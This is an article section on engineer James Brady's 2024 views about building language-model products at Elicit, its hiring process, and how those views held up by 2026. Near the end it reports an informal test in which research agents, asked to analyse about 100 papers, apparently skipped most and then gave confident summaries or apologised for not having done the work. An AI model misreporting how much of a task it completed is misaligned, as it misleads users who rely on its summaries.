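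## His views on building software with language models

In June 2024, Brady set out his views on building AI products in an article he wrote with Adam Wiggins for Latent Space and in the accompanying interview. His main claim was that most of the work is ordinary software engineering around one component, the language model, which is slow, erratic and prone to fail. In his view, a company therefore mostly needs good engineers who know how language models behave, and fewer people who could train one.

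Brady and Wiggins use the term "AI engineer" for someone with conventional engineering skills who also understands language models and how to prompt them, without being a machine-learning expert. They compare the job to early iPhone development, where good app developers didn't need to know the physics of a touchscreen but did need to know what it could do and how little processing power and storage the phone had. The podcast's host, swyx, who had popularised the term, said the job was about 90 per cent software engineering. Brady said Elicit had been hiring for the role since before it had a name.

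This view is convenient for Brady, who came to AI after fifteen years of ordinary software work. But he still saw a role for machine-learning experts. Elicit employed some, and he expected AI engineers to know enough to work with them.

### The fault-first mindset

A program that calls a payment service gets a reply in a fraction of a second, in an agreed format. A language model in 2024 could take tens of seconds to reply, and the wait varied greatly. According to figures Brady looked up just before the interview, Elicit's P90 latency (the time within which 90 per cent of calls finish) normally varied tenfold over half an hour or an hour.

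Calls to the models also failed often, even in normal operation. Replies sometimes came back in slightly malformed JSON, the standard format for passing structured data between programs. The same prompt could produce very different answers twice in a row.

Brady assumed that all of this would happen and designed for it from the start, which he called a "fault-first mindset". Elicit's software retried calls that failed, gave up on calls that took too long, and ran many calls in parallel. He said these methods were not new; engineers on very large systems have used them for years. Brady was struck that an AI product needs them from its first day, even with few users.

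Suppose, for example, that answering one request takes 20 calls to a model, and each call independently fails 5 per cent of the time. At least one call then fails in about 64 per cent of requests (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the software retries each failed call once, a call fails for good only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05²). The share of requests with a failure then drops to about 5 per cent, and the retries add an average of one call per request.

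The same arithmetic applies to waiting times. If the 20 calls run in parallel, the user waits for the slowest one. Ninety per cent of individual calls finish within the P90 time, but all 20 do so in only about 12 per cent of requests (0.9²⁰). This is one reason to show each result as it arrives.

Retries work this well only when failures are independent. If the provider is overloaded, the second attempt will probably fail too. Wiggins added that retries cost money, and that Elicit's engineers worried about how to balance user experience against cost.

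Elicit also tried to catch mistakes before the software ran. A type specifies what a piece of data looks like, for example that a paper's year of publication is a number. Elicit declared its types once, in the Python code on its servers, and a tool generated matching types for the TypeScript code in the user's browser. If someone changed the data on one side, the other side's code would no longer match, and the engineers could find out before users did. Brady thought Elicit would probably have done this even without language models, but that it mattered more with them because engineers have to convert a model's loosely structured output into a defined format.

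The other precaution was checked exceptions. An exception is the signal a program raises when something goes wrong. If exceptions are checked, the engineer's tools flag any code that ignores an error it might receive. Python doesn't have this feature built in, and Brady admitted that few programmers like it. Elicit used it because it forced the team to think about every way a call could fail.

All these techniques handle failures that software can detect, but a false answer that is fluent and correctly formatted raises no exception. Someone on the podcast, probably the host, made this point about invented facts, which a company's tests can miss if the tests cover too few examples.

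Programmers learn early to distrust whatever users type in, but once they have checked it, they can treat everything further inside the program as predictable. Brady recognised that a language model puts something unpredictable at the program's core, so engineers have to think defensively "downwards as well as upwards".

### The ML-first mindset

Brady also advised engineers to let the model do as much of the work as it can and to accept less control over how it does it, which is in tension with his first piece of advice. He called this an ML-first approach and said it was his biggest adjustment when he joined.

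Brady gave the example of a disagreement he had with Andreas Stuhlmüller soon after arriving. The team wanted a model to write text in which each claim had a number pointing to a footnote. Brady wanted to guarantee that the numbers would always be there and match the footnotes. Stuhlmüller suggested showing the model a couple of examples, then processing its output with a regular expression, a search pattern that can find, for example, every number in square brackets. Brady was uncomfortable with this because the model "could literally say anything".

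He told the story at his own expense, as a lesson in letting go, but didn't say how well the feature worked. Both men were working on the easier part of the problem. A regular expression can find a citation, and a few more lines of code can check that it matches a footnote. Neither this check nor Brady's guaranteed structure shows whether the cited paper supports the claim, which is what a researcher most needs to know.

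Brady said a model given too much to do at once can become confused, repeat itself or go off in a random direction. But an engineer can also constrain a model too tightly, or divide a problem so finely that the model's abilities are wasted. This second concern is in some tension with Ought's safety case for factored cognition, but Brady and Wiggins still wanted candidates with some experience of factored cognition, including deciding which pieces to give to a model and which to leave to ordinary code.

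He also saw that the two mindsets could conflict in one person. The stereotypical expert in fault-tolerant systems has spent decades at a huge company and may find it hard to give up control. Someone early in their career may explore more freely but have less practice at making systems robust. Brady was happy to hire either kind of engineer if they were willing to work on their weaker side.

### Fallbacks and gateways

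Elicit's search had a fallback, a common safeguard in which a substitute takes over when the usual service fails. When a main search provider became slow and unreliable, the substitute gave users worse results, and Wiggins noted that new users in particular had no way of knowing this. Brady later decided that using the fallback was a mistake. In the week of the interview, the team changed the feature to show an error message instead.

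This was surely the right choice for a research tool. Someone who sees an error knows to come back later, but someone shown a poor list of papers may conclude that no better ones exist.

Brady thought a fallback made more sense when the substitute was nearly as good, such as another company's language model that performs within a few percentage points of the original. Even then, each model needs its own prompt, and a fallback that nobody uses tends to stop working unnoticed. So Elicit kept fallbacks only for some crucial functions. Wiggins was more optimistic about them, because the team was changing its models and prompts so often that a substitute had little time to become outdated.

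Swyx then asked about AI gateways, which are internal services that handle all of a company's calls to language models so that the company can set rules in one place. He had heard that businesses such as Salesforce and Walmart were building them. Brady thought they could make sense for large organisations, especially those with legal duties about data. If a customer's data must stay in the EU, for example, a gateway could stop an engineer from accidentally sending it to a model in the United States.

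Brady rejected the idea of a model gateway for Elicit. Elicit's advantage lay in which models it used and how it combined them, and he thought a layer of standardisation would slow down experiments. He had heard the case for gateways while advising a couple of companies that were trying to sell them. His objection applies most strongly to a gateway that hides the differences between models. A simple one that only recorded calls and costs would have taken little control away from his team.

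### How he hired

Elicit looked for three qualities in an AI engineer: conventional software skills, real curiosity about language models, and a fault-first mindset. Candidates first had a 30-minute conversation about the role and their goals. They then spent an hour coding changes to a small web app, with the interviewers acting as product managers. After that, they talked through their career, including its low points, for 60 to 90 minutes. Finally, they spent half a day with the team in Oakland.

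The coding tasks closely resembled the job. A candidate might have to make a feature send its results bit by bit, or stop work in progress when the user closes the tab. Brady said most interviews focus on what happens when everything works, and candidates add at the end that they would handle errors. Elicit designed its exercise so that candidates had to handle errors to finish it. In a second exercise, on system design, interviewers asked what would happen if a machine failed or the network became very slow.

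Elicit had no separate machine-learning interview because Brady didn't think one would help. He judged candidates' curiosity from conversation, their side projects, and whether they had a view on what Elicit was doing. He wrote that his heart sank when people said they were excited to learn about machine learning but had not started, even though so much good material was free.

Brady disliked arbitrary puzzles and wanted the interview to simulate working together, partly so that candidates could judge Elicit. This is sensible, but he offered no evidence, such as how new hires later performed, that it picked better engineers than other methods.

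To find candidates, Brady looked for interesting side projects and wrote to experienced engineers on LinkedIn. Less experienced people were harder to find, so Elicit tried to attract them with blog posts and challenges. It also recruited through the AI safety and effective altruism movements, which Brady said it was affiliated with. He had been to a few EA Global conferences, and Elicit had hired people through the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. These networks are an easy way to find people who already care about a company's mission, but a company that relied heavily on them would miss many good engineers.

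### His 2024 predictions

In the interview, Brady guessed what would change over the next five years, calling his guess a "hot take". Only about half of that time has passed.

Brady expected that people would be able to build good AI products without wording prompts very carefully, and that skill at wording them would not set people apart for long. He seems to have been right. By late 2025, developers were talking more about context engineering, which means choosing what information a model has when it answers. In Chroma's *Drew Breunig on the Origins of Context Engineering* (2025), Breunig and his interviewer discuss why managing context better often brings bigger gains than the underlying model alone. Chroma sells a database for supplying that context, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Brady's prediction is also easy to overstate, since deciding what to tell a model is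 still part of writing a prompt.

Brady expected setting up a problem for a model to stay difficult for longer. Elicit's March 2026 post *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* offers some support for this. Surprisingly many candidates had an AI agent start writing code before they had worked out an approach. One of the best candidates spent the first ten minutes on the specification and noticed a gap that most others missed. But that candidate also used agents to help draft and criticise the plan, so models were already doing some of the work of setting up the problem.

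Brady's last prediction was that unreliability would not be solved quickly, because the industry had no accepted way of handling it at large scale even in conventional software. This was too pessimistic about the format of replies. In August 2024, two months after the interview, OpenAI released Structured Outputs. A developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the fields the reply must contain, and the system prevents the model from generating text that would violate it. Other major providers now offer something similar. A reply can still stop partway through, but engineers spend much less time repairing malformed JSON. The feature also provides much of the guaranteed structure that Brady had wanted for citations.

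He was right about content. In December 2025 Elicit compared several leading models and preferred Claude Opus 4.5 partly because it produced fewer hallucinations (invented facts), so the problem had lessened but not disappeared. Stuhlmüller gave a more worrying example in The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview with Elicit's founders. His team asked several research agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When the team asked how many the agents had actually analysed, he said, the typical reply was an apology for not having done it.

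This was an informal test by a company that sells a product to address the problem, and Stuhlmüller gave no count of the papers each agent had read. Still, the test shows a kind of failure that Brady's 2024 toolkit would miss. An agent that skips most of the papers and then writes a confident summary does not time out or return an error, so nothing triggers a retry.

To address this, Elicit designed its own small programming language as part of a rebuild that began in spring 2025. The agent writes a short program in the language, and Elicit's software runs every step. A program might screen all the papers and then extract data from each. Jungwon Byun said this means the 9,999th document gets the same treatment as the fifth. This setup guarantees that each step runs, but a model can still misread a paper along the way.

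The design combines both sides of the old argument about citations. Ordinary code enforces the process, as Brady would have wanted, while the model decides what the process should be. Byun said the team was also trying not to make the system so rigid that it wasted the models' abilities. The language is also a layer of abstraction, the kind of thing Brady had said would get in Elicit's way. But Elicit built it for its own needs, after years of experience with the problem, and kept control of it.

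Waits are also still long even though models are faster, because people now give them longer tasks. Stuhlmüller described waiting about ten minutes while Elicit reran the computational experiments in one of his old papers. Code that can stream partial results, or stop work that's no longer wanted, is at least as useful for a task like that as it was for a single slow reply.

### Where the hiring advice has dated

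The advice on coding interviews has aged worst. The problem was already visible in January 2024, when Elicit published *Coding Assistants in Technical Interviews*. Elicit let candidates use AI tools as long as they understood the resulting code. The author had become more cautious after a candidate pasted a whole file into the coding tool Cursor and asked what was wrong with it. Cursor found the bug that was holding the candidate back, which impressed the author but revealed little about the candidate.

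By March 2026, all of Elicit's engineers were spending most of their day directing teams of agents. According to Elicit, a coding tool could solve most of the technical tasks in its two-year-old interview within a couple of minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 solved a new take-home exercise, written in 2025, more or less in one go.

Elicit published both posts without a byline, but Brady probably wrote them. He was still head of engineering in March 2026, and the later post's author refers to the earlier one as their own. Three days after the later post appeared, a Hacker News user named jamesbrady shared it under the title *What distinguishes great engineers when AI writes the code?* (2026).

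Other employers had the same problem. Canva's *Yes you can use AI in our interviews* reports that AI assistants could easily solve traditional coding questions. Applied Intuition banned AI in its interviews until recently, as Viswanadha, Altman and Feldman explain in *Hiring Engineers for the Age of Agents* (2026). Meta, Google and Rippling have also begun allowing AI assistants in technical interviews, according to WashU McKelvey Connect's *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews* (2026).

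Elicit's deeper technical interviews now include more work than anyone could finish in the time allowed. Candidates can use any AI tools they like, and interviewers watch what they do first, which assumptions they check and whether they really review what the agents produce. The candidate who found the gap in the specification did not complete every requirement but could explain each choice. Elicit found it easy to reject others who let an agent run without permission checks and accepted everything it wrote.

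Elicit has also changed its system-design interview. It now asks candidates about systems they have worked on, and the author doubts that it still makes sense to have them sketch an imaginary one on a whiteboard. Candidates still can't use AI in that interview, in conversations about values and product sense, or in some basic coding tests.

Brady's principle that an interview should resemble the job still holds, so his interview exercises had to change as the job changed. The fault-first mindset is still useful too, but engineers now have to apply it to code that agents write as well as to the replies a product gets from a model. By the founders' 2026 interview, Elicit's automated coding system, called the Line, was delivering 30 to 50 code changes a week. The programmer Simon Willison similarly wrote in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* (2026)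 that "the bottleneck has moved to testing". Yet Elicit often saw candidates skim and approve large sets of changes that they could not possibly have read.

The March post says that even understanding the code might stop mattering, perhaps soon, because checking a model's Python would become as pointless as checking the machine instructions that a compiler produces. Programmers stopped checking those instructions because compilers are predictable and very rarely wrong. Elicit was not yet treating its agents like compilers, and planned to start testing candidates directly on how well they review code.
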